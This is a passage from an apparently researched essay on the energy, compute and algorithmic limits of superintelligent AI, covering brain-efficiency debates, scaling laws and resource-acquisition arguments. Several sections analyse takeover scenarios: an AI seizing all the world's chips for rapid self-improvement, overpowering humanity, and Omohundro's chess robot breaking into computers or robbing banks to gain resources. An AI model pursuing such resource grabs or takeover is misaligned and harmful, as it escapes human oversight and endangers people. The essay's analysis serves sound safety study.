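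| Basis for the brain's computation | Power to match one brain | Three times one brain | Three times eight billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as printed | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected | 8.1 × 10¹³ W | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| Carlsmith, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 45 kW | 140 kW | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ W |
| Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 450 W | 1.4 kW | 1.1 × 10¹³ W |
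| Carlsmith, 10¹³ FLOP per second | 4.5 W | 14 W | 1.1 × 10¹¹ W |

In the tests described earlier, real programs reached at most a quarter of a chip's rated speed, so the numbers in the lower rows should probably be several times higher. That correction is small compared with a gap of nearly 14 orders of magnitude within one column.

The factor G is also hard to interpret, because multiplying by eight billion treats humanity as one computer working on one problem. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together do not produce ten times the output of one, and they offer the factor only as a rough estimate.

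### Does simulating neurons measure intelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan assume that any design must match the brain's computation. These figures follow from that premise only if the simulation measures that computation correctly. They think the simulation, if anything, underestimates it, and say that simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice".

We can test this with the Landauer bound. By their figures, simulating a human brain would take 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second at a thirty-thousandth of natural speed, or about 4.4 × 10²³ at full speed. That is 65 times the number of bits per second that the bound allows a 20-watt brain to erase, and on ordinary hardware each FLOP erases many bits. Unless the brain avoids nearly all erasure, it cannot be doing that much computation, and most of the simulation's work must go into calculating what the molecules and currents do by themselves. Weather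 forecasting similarly takes a supercomputer even though the atmosphere isn't computing anything.

Stiefel and Coggan also acknowledge that a less detailed imitation might use a thousandth of the energy, which they say would reduce the problem without solving it. But a thousandth of their printed figure for a single-brain superintelligence is 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, which is less than the generating capacity of the United States. Correcting f reduces this to a fifth of that capacity.

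Even if the simulation were an exact measure of the brain, f would still vary from task to task. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour, during which the brain uses 43,000 joules. A computer needs roughly 10,000 comparisons. Even at ten operations per comparison and 25 nanojoules per operation, Sandberg's average for computers of the time, it uses 2.5 millijoules. The brain uses 17 million times as much energy. Simulating that person's brain during the sorting would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules.

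Stiefel and Coggan would object that sorting is a narrow task, since they exclude success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence. That objection to this example is reasonable. Whether general ability needs the brain's full detail was an open question when they wrote in 2023, and the AI systems built since then provide more direct evidence than any calculation.

### Krauss's ten terawatts

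The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in fewer steps. As quoted in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, 10¹² times the brain's 10 watts. If computers double in efficiency every three years, as he assumed, closing that gap would take 40 doublings, or about 120 years. He thought it extremely unlikely that computers could sustain that doubling without a fundamental change in design.

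Sandberg replied that the doubling time was 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. His larger objection was to the 10 terawatts. At 25 nanojoules per operation, that much power implies that the brain performs 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 10²² if the calculation uses the more efficient graphics chips of the day. Most published estimates were lower, with a median of about 10¹⁸ in one collection. Graphics chips could also transcribe speech fairly well by then. Krauss's figure would make speech only 10⁻¹¹ of what a brain does, which is implausibly small even for a minor part of its work.

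He adds that one can get any energy figure by choosing the assumed number of operations. An AI might save two orders of magnitude by leaving out unnecessary biological detail and one or two more by using specialised chips. It might also directly perform a task that people can do only through slow, general-purpose thought. He thinks the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist, and that a limit on AI would have to be tighter than this to be reassuring.

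### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Krauss and Stiefel and Coggan stress how far computers lag behind the brain. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, asks how far the brain itself is from the limits. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he argues that no conventional machine with the same power and size could do much better. By conventional he means *irreversible*, that is, a machine that erases bits as it goes. His energy argument has five steps:

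1. A switch that works reliably at room temperature needs about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. This is 56 times the Landauer bound.
2. A wire acts like a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses a similar amount of energy to pass a bit on. This comes to about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what engineers measure on real chips.
3. At that rate, the signals on the brain's wiring need 0.1 to 1 watt.
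4. A synapse performs roughly one multiplication per signal. To do this with 8-bit precision it needs about 100,000 charged particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.
5. The brain uses about 10 watts, so it is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit.

His two estimates add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, so by his own figures the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum power.

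Cannell wrote this partly to rebut Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky holds that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because it has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre after every spike. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell calculates what closing that gap would require. The brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. A millionth of that is less than one electronvolt, which would have to cover reading a memory, multiplying and writing the result. He concludes that only a reversible computer could run on so little energy, and that it would be slower, larger and harder to build.

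The brain's distance from the practical limit affects how fast AI could progress. Suppose an AI as capable as a person could improve its own design, and each improved version could do the same. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, AI might match it early and still have six orders of hardware improvement left, which it might exploit very quickly. If the brain is near the limit, hardware has to use up most of its possible improvement just to match the brain's efficiency. Cannell estimates that graphics chips are only one or two orders of magnitude from their own limit. He also expects little undiscovered room for improvement in software, because evolution and AI researchers independently arrived at similar neural networks.

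A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that an AI could match human abilities while its hardware was still much less efficient than the brain, by using more of it. Self-improvement could then begin while the hardware still had plenty of room to improve.

### The dispute over wires

Step 2 drew the strongest technical criticism. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that moving a bit has no minimum energy per millimetre. Circuits charge their wires to about 500 millivolts only because transistors need that much to switch. A signal of 0.7 millivolts would be enough to be readable over the thermal noise in the wire. Energy grows with the square of voltage, so today's wires use roughly a million times more energy than sending the signal requires.

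Reaching that minimum would take a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a different kind of switch. Byrnes describes several candidates, including mechanical switches, and says some have worked in the laboratory. He is not confident that any will reach commercial chips.

The two theories give similar energies for present chips, which Byrnes considers a coincidence, but different ones at low voltages. Cannell estimates that cutting the voltage from 1 volt to 0.1 cuts the energy tenfold, to 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The usual formula for charging a wire gives a hundredfold cut, to 2 femtojoules with a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre.

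In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's essay persuasive enough to give a talk on it, held a contest to check it. Four critics, including Byrnes, won $150 each. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a counterexample based on a 100-metre coaxial cable. The cable loses 0.906 watts of a one-watt signal as heat and can carry 160 billion bits per second, so each bit loses about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. Gietelink Oldenziel became much more sceptical of the tile model but still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

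Cannell replied that he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between size and energy. A coaxial cable uses little energy per bit because it is enormous by the standards of a chip, and a brain's worth of such cables could not fit in a small space. He also finds it telling that nerve fibres and copper wires need similar energy per bit despite being made of very different materials. The trade-off claim is weaker and more plausible than the original, but it no longer sets a minimum energy per bit for wires.

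Even if wires used no energy, Cannell's minimum for the brain would fall by only about half, because his estimate for synapses would remain. The CMOS model by Ho and colleagues gives some independent evidence. At its central estimate of the limit for 16-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about a third of a watt, excluding memory. That is about a thirtieth of the brain's 10 watts, so conventional chips may eventually beat the brain's efficiency by an order of magnitude or more, though not by six orders of magnitude.

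### Larger machines and more power

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his conclusion is about a machine that uses 10 watts and fits in a skull, and an AI doesn't have to meet either condition. Critics on LessWrong pointed out that a superintelligence could be the size of a factory. Similarly, a jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it flies faster and carries hundreds of people.

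By Cannell's figures, a brain-like machine would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than the brain, and 10 megawatts, the power of a small data centre, to run a million times faster. The faster machine would become hotter than the surface of the Sun if it were packed into the volume of a brain. It could be cooled if it were spread over a building, which is compatible with Sandberg's calculation that a mind at a million times human speed has to fit within 30 metres. But no such hardware exists. Present chips keep most of a model's numbers in separate memory, and Cannell estimated that one graphics chip had less than a thousandth of the memory a brain-sized network needs. About a thousand chips could hold the network, but they would run a thousand copies of the same mind at roughly human speed, on about a kilowatt per copy, rather than one copy a thousand times faster.

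He accepts that energy would not seriously constrain the first human-level AI, but claims it would constrain a superintelligence able to overpower humanity, since such a system would need more computation than all human brains together. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he calculated that the world's entire power output, which he put at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each. Chips were an even tighter limit. A one-gigawatt data centre would have cost over a hundred billion dollars and needed about a million high-end graphics chips, when Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 a year.

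The limited supply of chips was a good reason to doubt that an AI could take over within days, but a temporary one, since AI data centres had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. An AI also may not need more brainpower than all of humanity to overpower it, since people and governments have dominated much larger populations without having more combined brainpower than them.

The world's eight billion human brains together draw 160 gigawatts, about five times the AI power capacity of 2025. If engineers could build hardware as efficient as the brain, that much power would be enough to match the computation of everyone alive.

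### The estimates and the machines of 2026

The leading AI models of late 2026 match or exceed skilled people in much intellectual work, including programming and research mathematics. By Stiefel and Coggan's printed figures, a machine equal to one human brain would need 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is more than 10,000 times the capacity of all the AI data centres at the end of 2025, which were serving many users at once. With f corrected, the requirement is still 2,700 times that capacity, and Krauss's 10 terawatts are about 330 times. These estimates may describe the power needed to simulate a brain, but they are far too high for the power needed to do much of a brain's work.

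These models may lack some human abilities, such as moving a body through an unfamiliar place or learning continually from a few experiences. Matching those abilities might take far more computing power if they depended on the inner workings of every cell. But then mathematics and programming, which people find hard, would have to take little computation, while the other abilities took many orders of magnitude more.

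In Zand and colleagues' test, Llama-3-70B produced 11,000 tokens per second on eight chips that draw up to about a kilowatt each, so a token takes about 0.7 joules. Generating text at the pace of ordinary speech, roughly three tokens a second, therefore accounts for a little over 2 watts of that power. It takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Llama-3-70B is old and fairly small. A model that used a hundred times as much computation per token would draw over 200 watts at the same pace, and long chains of intermediate reasoning can multiply the total again. Even a total of 100 kilowatts would be almost nine orders of magnitude below Stiefel and Coggan's corrected figure for one brain.

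Carlsmith's central estimate looks much more plausible given these numbers, but they can't confirm it, because a language model works differently from a brain and may need more or less computation for the same result.

Cannell's predictions have a mixed record. He was right that graphics chips would improve slowly in energy per operation when the number format stayed the same. The energy efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic rose only 1.6-fold between the H100 and Rubin. He was also right to expect that an AI doing human-level work would need about a kilowatt rather than a terawatt.

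However, Cannell's bound on rapid self-improvement has weakened because the stock of hardware has grown. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he assumed a world supply of one million high-end chips, which could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If training a human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP and each further level took ten times more, an AI that seized every chip on Earth would fall just short of one level above human in a week. The 30 gigawatts of hardware in 2025, at the H100's 16-bit rating, could perform up to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, about 40 times as much. By the same reasoning, a week would now be enough for two levels. Cannell also doubted that any AI could gain control of so many chips or use them together efficiently, and those doubts do not depend on how close the brain is to a physical limit.

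The brain still has its greatest advantage in training. A 20-watt brain uses about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules in thirty years. The largest training run of known size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take at least 3.6 × 10¹⁴ joules at the H100's 16-bit rating, nearly 20,000 times as much. But developers use that energy only once and can then copy the trained model onto as many machines as they like, whereas every human brain has to learn from the beginning.

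## What additional computation buys

Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform, but the value of extra operations depends on the task. The best measurements come from training language models, where each tenfold increase in computation reduces prediction error by a roughly constant fraction. By that measure, returns diminish steeply. The same increase looks much more useful if we measure the length of the tasks a model can finish. In a contest, even a small advantage may be enough to win.

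### The power law for training

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the training computation, C:

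loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. A tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 11%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the many orders of magnitude over which it holds, rather than to its exponent. That range lets developers use models trained with little computation to predict how well one trained with far more will do. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

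The millionfold figure is now mostly of historical interest. Some of the loss can never go away, because no model can know which name a novelist will choose for the next character. Newer laws therefore include a floor and apply the power law only to the part above it. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a paper from Meta, fitted a law of this kind to their own language models:

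loss = floor + 116.5 × C^(−0.091)

Here C is in FLOP, and scaling laws count FLOP in all number formats alike.

The loss is 1.16 above its floor at 10²² FLOP and 0.76 above it at 10²⁴. Each further hundredfold increase in computation removes another 34% of that remaining excess.

Under this law, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 2,000 times the computation. Most of the drop from a million comes from halving only that part instead of the total loss, rather than from more efficient training, because *Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that a law without a floor still gives an exponent of about 0.05 when fitted to later data. Once the floor makes up more than half of the total loss, no amount of computation can halve that total.

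### Exponents in other fields

A more detailed law separates the number of parameters, N, from the amount of training data, D:

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

A model processes every piece of data with its parameters, so training computation C is proportional to the number of parameters N times the amount of data D. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that if developers divide a computation budget optimally between parameters and data, the loss above the floor falls as C to the power −αβ/(α + β). The exponents vary widely between fields.

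| Training data | α | β | Exponent for computation | Computation to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (DeepMind's Chinchilla, 2022) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 90 times |
| Measurements of single cells | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Sprays of particles from collisions | 0.225 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 3 million times |

The values for cells come from *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) and those for particles from *Predict before you train* (2026). Such an exponent depends on the data and the training method rather than on a general law of nature, and a better method could change it.

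The estimates are also less certain than they look. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found that scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable. Bu and colleagues used models with up to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. The fit is impressive, but the 7-billion-parameter model took only about three times as much computation as the largest model used to predict its loss.

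### When data run short

The formula also predicts that added computation helps less when the data do not grow. Suppose that model size and data each account for half of the loss above the floor. With Chinchilla's exponents, 10,000 times the computation removes 76% of that loss if the data can grow too. If all of it goes into a larger model trained on the same data, it removes 48%, and no amount of computation could remove more than half.

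*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a computational neuroscientist, predicts that this will stop AI at around the level of a very intelligent person. It assumes that developers already train on a tenth of all books and the internet, and concludes that the rest would bring only small improvements. By the same formula, ten times the data would cut the data term by 48%, a substantial gain that developers could make only once.

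People learn from far less text than language models do. *But won’t we run out of data*, a web page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, takes this as proof that more data-efficient methods are possible. If so, a data shortage would slow progress only until someone found them. AI can also generate its own data where it can check the results, as game-playing systems do by playing against themselves. The essay accepts this for games but argues that a simulation of the wider world contains only what its designers already know. That argument is stronger for biology than for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check an answer without being given it beforehand.

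### Computation spent on answering

Developers can also use more computation after training by letting a model work longer on a question, which is called *inference-time scaling*. Unlike training, this extra computation must be repeated for every question.

An example from October 2026 shows how much computation can achieve. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's research models found a fundamentally new method for this problem with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Anthropic does not give the energy used. At 70 joules per token, a hundred times the figure for Llama-3-70B, the total would be about 10⁹ joules, which the one-kilogram machine's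 power supply would deliver in 11 days. The 14 million tokens may not include unsuccessful attempts on this or other problems.

Letting a model work for longer doesn't always improve its results. *UltraHorizon* (2025) tested GLM-4.5, a 2025 language model, in three simulated environments where it had to discover hidden rules. The researchers ran the model 32 times at each of several step limits. In one environment, the average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In another, the model did best with only 25 steps, and in the third it did poorly at every limit. The researchers think the model accumulated more information than it could organise. Although the evidence comes from one older model, it suggests that extra inference computation is useful only if the system can keep track of its own work.

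### Searches that double with every item

The argument from *computational complexity*, the study of how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, does not depend on how AI systems learn. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through n cities. The best exact methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps, so each additional city doubles the work. A thousand times more hardware can handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

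The table shows the largest n that the one-kilogram machine could handle in a year under the physical limits derived earlier. It overstates what the machine could do because it ignores memory and counts each FLOP, erasure or bit flip as a complete step.

| Speed of the machine | Steps per second | Largest n in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One kilowatt at Rubin's rated efficiency, 8-bit FLOP | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ | 78 |
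| One kilowatt at the Landauer bound, bit erasures | 3.5 × 10²³ | 103 |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram, bit flips | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 193 |

Increasing speed by almost 35 orders of magnitude adds only 115 cities. If intelligence consisted of searches like this, a superintelligence would gain very little from better hardware.

A simpler problem, *subset sum*, illustrates several ways around the difficulty. The task is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Trying every selection from n numbers takes 2ⁿ steps.

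A better algorithm splits the list in half, computes every sum each half can produce, and looks for two sums, one from each half, that add up to the target. This takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so at Rubin's speed the machine could handle 156 numbers instead of 78. With the old method, reaching the Landauer bound would have added only 25 numbers. However, the new method needs a lot of memory to store the sums.

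Real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. If the list contains 1,000 prices, all whole numbers below a million, no total can exceed a billion. A program can take the prices one at a time and mark every total that can be made from the prices so far. This takes at most about 10¹² steps, whereas there are about 10³⁰¹ selections to try.

An approximate answer may also be good enough. If the numbers have fifty digits, the program can scale them down so that the largest is a million, round them and use the same method. If an exact solution exists, this finds a selection that misses the target by at most about 0.1% of the largest number.

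*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, adds that a machine may be able to avoid the hard problem. The post expects some encryption to be unbreakable even for a superintelligence, but a machine with physical power over the owner of a bitcoin wallet would not need to break it. In the comments, one reader objects that intelligence is still ultimately a matter of trying possibilities. The author replies that people design engines and processors, which evolution could not produce in billions of years, without trying every arrangement of parts. Another reader points out that errors accumulate in a plan made of many approximate steps. This objection is more serious because it applies even when every step is easy.

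Finally, rivals face the same difficulty. Even if nobody can find the shortest route, a delivery company whose routes are 2% shorter than its competitors' has lower costs.

The new results on 3-SAT show how little such theory can tell us about problems of ordinary size. Researchers had long assumed that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero, a conjecture called the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved it in October 2026. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's method grows as n log log n/√(log n), which is slower than any fixed multiple of n. But he adds that the method brings nothing new for subset sum or the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

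It has no practical use for 3-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the trouble to the field's definition of an efficient algorithm, which includes even algorithms that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. This also weakens the complexity argument, because a proof that a problem becomes intractable as n grows does not show that the cases an AI faces are intractable.

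### Faster multiplication and Fourier transforms

Most everyday computing tasks take far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, and better algorithms can reduce that number further. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. By 2021 mathematicians had brought this down to about n log n, which most of them believed was the minimum. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸².

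In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), who helped develop the n log n method, calls the new algorithm an enormous advance. By the standards of the theory, the improvement is far larger than any other since 1971, but numerically it is tiny. For a number with 10⁸⁰ digits, about one for each atom in the observable universe, the new formula gives a step count that is lower by less than one part in 10⁵⁴.

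The *Fourier transform*, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies, has a similar history. Computing it directly takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is 2 × 10⁷ operations instead of 10¹², or about 50,000 times fewer. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 is faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense" (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*).

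In November OpenAI went further and proved that the minimum is about n√(log n) for circuits that combine values through weighted sums. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that for a million samples this could reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of four or five. This estimate leaves out constant factors and data movement, which takes most of the time in practice.

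A third result matters more for AI, since most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and columns. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved in November that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for the ordinary method. Software gains are therefore limited, as hardware gains are, because no exact general method can reduce the multiplications at this size by more than a factor of 2,000. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

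Software has nevertheless made AI far more efficient, mainly by reaching the same result with fewer multiplications. *But won't we run out of data* cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction by a factor of about 90,000. The 9/4 minimum does not restrict such gains.

### Error, score and task length

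In arguing against continued progress, Dettmers assumes that steady gains in AI take exponentially growing computation. Whether this is true depends on how we measure the gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how several common measures follow from the same loss.

1. If the loss above the floor is L per token, the model chooses the right token with a probability of about e^(−L).
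2. If an answer takes T tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability e^(−LT).
3. When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore about LT. Halving it means halving L, which on Chinchilla's law takes about 90 times the computation.

The table shows how a model improves as training computation grows, if it starts with a mistake in one of every ten steps of a task and cannot correct its mistakes.

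| Training computation | Steps done correctly | Longest task with a 50% chance of success | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 steps | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 90 | 95% | 14 steps | 36% | 0.004% |
| 8,100 | 97.5% | 27 steps | 60% | 0.6% |
| 730,000 | 98.75% | 55 steps | 78% | 8% |

If a benchmark score is the percentage of steps done correctly, each 90-fold increase in computation adds half as many points as the previous one. Steady gains would require computation to grow faster than exponentially, and they could not continue past 100%.

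If progress is measured by how many times the error rate has halved, each 90-fold increase in computation adds one unit. On this scale, linear progress takes exactly exponential resources. Fogelson and colleagues note that an index of general capability, which other researchers derived from many benchmarks, also rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation.

Task length doubles with every 90-fold increase in computation, so the computation required grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length. This growth is very steep but not exponential, so if computation grows exponentially, task length does too.

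The economic value of more computation can follow any of these patterns, depending on task length. A customer who pays only for completed five-step tasks gets most of the benefit from the early increases. For 20-step tasks, the returns begin to fall at the last increase in the table. For 200-step tasks, each increase adds more completed work than all the earlier ones combined.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also argues that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. But in the paper's experiments, the accuracy of real models did not stay constant through a long task, and models may correct some of their mistakes. Additional computation could therefore extend task length by more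 or less than the table suggests.

### How a small lead can decide a contest

Whether a developer with more hardware appears to keep its lead also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose two developers start with an error rate of 10%. Better chips and software increase the first one's effective compute fourfold each year. The second also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows tenfold annually. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the gap between their scores peaks at about 1.8 percentage points after three or four years and falls to 0.9 after ten. But by then, the second developer's model can handle tasks of about 240 steps, compared with 58 for the first.

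Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, but on a measure without one, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. They compare two engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, so a cheap model eventually serves her almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, so he always has a reason to pay for the best model.

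A small difference in ability can also have a large effect in a direct contest with many rounds. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round has little advantage in a single round, but will win the majority of 10,000 independent rounds about 98% of the time.

Unpredictability limits what a lead can achieve. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that even an AI a thousand times smarter than people could not foresee events in a complex world, where tiny differences have large effects. The mathematics is similar to that of the 2ⁿ search. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by ten days. But an opponent faces the same limit, and ten more days of foresight could be decisive in a war or a financial market. The argument is stronger against plans that must work in every detail on the first attempt than against a system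 that can observe the results and adjust.

### More copies or faster ones

More hardware can support a more intelligent model, run more copies of an existing model, or run a single copy faster.

Copies work best when a task allows many independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

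If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 copies will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 more than 99% of the time, with each added copy helping less than the one before. If the chance is one in a million, 500 copies are almost useless, and a model that is ten times more likely to succeed helps as much as ten times as many copies. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the results usually overstate what the copies can do.

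Speed helps with work that cannot be divided among copies of a model. Harvey worked hard for two weeks on the new multiplication paper and understood only a small part of it. Claude Fable, the model he used, could read the whole paper in a few minutes and answer detailed questions about it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. A research project takes one AI system 100 days:

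- 50 days go to work that any number of copies can divide among themselves.
- 30 days go to reasoning in which every step depends on the one before.
- 20 days go to waiting for experiments.

With 100 copies, the project still takes 50.5 days, so a hundredfold increase in hardware makes it only about twice as fast. A single copy running 100 times faster would finish in 20.8 days. Both options need the same number of operations per second, but current chips are much better suited to running many copies than to running one copy faster. Neither option can bring the project below 20 days, because neither shortens the experiments.

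*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts most weight on this bottleneck. AI can produce hypotheses quickly, but testing them in the physical world takes time. The essay's example is drug development, where each new discovery has become steadily more expensive. It does not estimate how much of AI research itself is spent waiting for such tests.

The share differs between fields. OpenAI published its Fourier-transform result with a proof that a computer can check, and Maier reports that within a day a blogger had rebuilt and checked the proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. Mathematics can therefore use much more computation before verification slows it down. More copies of the model would not shorten a drug trial, which lasts as long as the patients take to respond.

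A more intelligent system can shorten the project where more copies cannot, because it can choose better experiments. If it needed only half as many, the waiting would fall from 20 days to 10. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that machine learning already greatly reduces the number of experiments researchers need in some fields, such as pharmaceuticals and materials science.

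## Whether a superintelligence would need more matter

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argue that a superintelligence would keep acquiring matter and energy because both help with almost any open-ended goal. Others, from Buckminster Fuller to John Smart, hold that advanced systems do more with less and have little reason to expand. But greater efficiency also makes each extra kilogram more productive, so it reduces the demand for matter only if the system wants a limited amount of output.

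### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists the basic resources as "space, time, free energy and matter", where *free energy* is energy that can do useful work. He calls the pursuit of these resources a *drive*, meaning a tendency that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts" it. His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would let it search further ahead, and more money would let it buy books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

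A system that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expects such systems to try to be the first to explore each region.

The same robot would also want to make "every joule of energy, every atom, every bit of storage" count. Omohundro adds that a system should divide resources among its parts so that the last unit given to each part adds the same amount to the goal. If we apply this rule to effort, a system should improve its hardware until the next hour of engineering gains less than an hour spent acquiring more matter. Improvements become harder as efficiency approaches a physical limit, so more of the effort should then go to acquiring matter.

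Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no serious rivals could use "far more than one planet's worth of resources" to run faster, create simulated lives, or build backups and defences. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use matter from elsewhere to compute better plans for that planet and to protect it. Expansion would take few of its resources, because a single spacecraft that can copy itself could eventually reach a large part of the observable universe. Bostrom therefore expects expansion to continue even under "steeply declining returns".

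Resources from distant stars arrive late, so they matter less to an agent that values the future less than the present. Bostrom argues that such an agent also gives less weight to the resources it would later spend launching more probes, so it has no reason to stop expanding once it has started. A high enough discount rate could still rule out the first probe. If the journey takes 20 years and the agent discounts by 10% a year, the probe's gains must be worth 6.7 times the resources spent on it. A probe that gives access to a whole planetary system would probably gain that much.

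The resources within a superintelligence's reach include those that people depend on. Bostrom notes that humans "certainly constitute physical resources", but our bodies would add very little, since their combined mass is about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. Land, sunlight and a cool climate are far more useful to a machine. If a superintelligence took all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would have 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and no crops could grow.

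### From Fuller to Smart

The designer Buckminster Fuller popularised the idea of doing more with less. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), he estimated that the share of humanity living in reasonable health and comfort had risen from under 1% to 44% in two-thirds of a century, even though the amount of metal available per person had continually fallen. He attributed this to people learning to do "progressively more with less".

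Fuller's figure is for metal per person, and the world's population more than doubled over the same period, so the total could have grown. He also argued that wealth can only increase, because it consists of energy, which nobody can destroy, and knowledge, which grows with every experiment. His point about energy is wrong for computing, which uses up free energy even though total energy is conserved. Once a computer has turned its supply into lukewarm heat, it cannot use that energy again.

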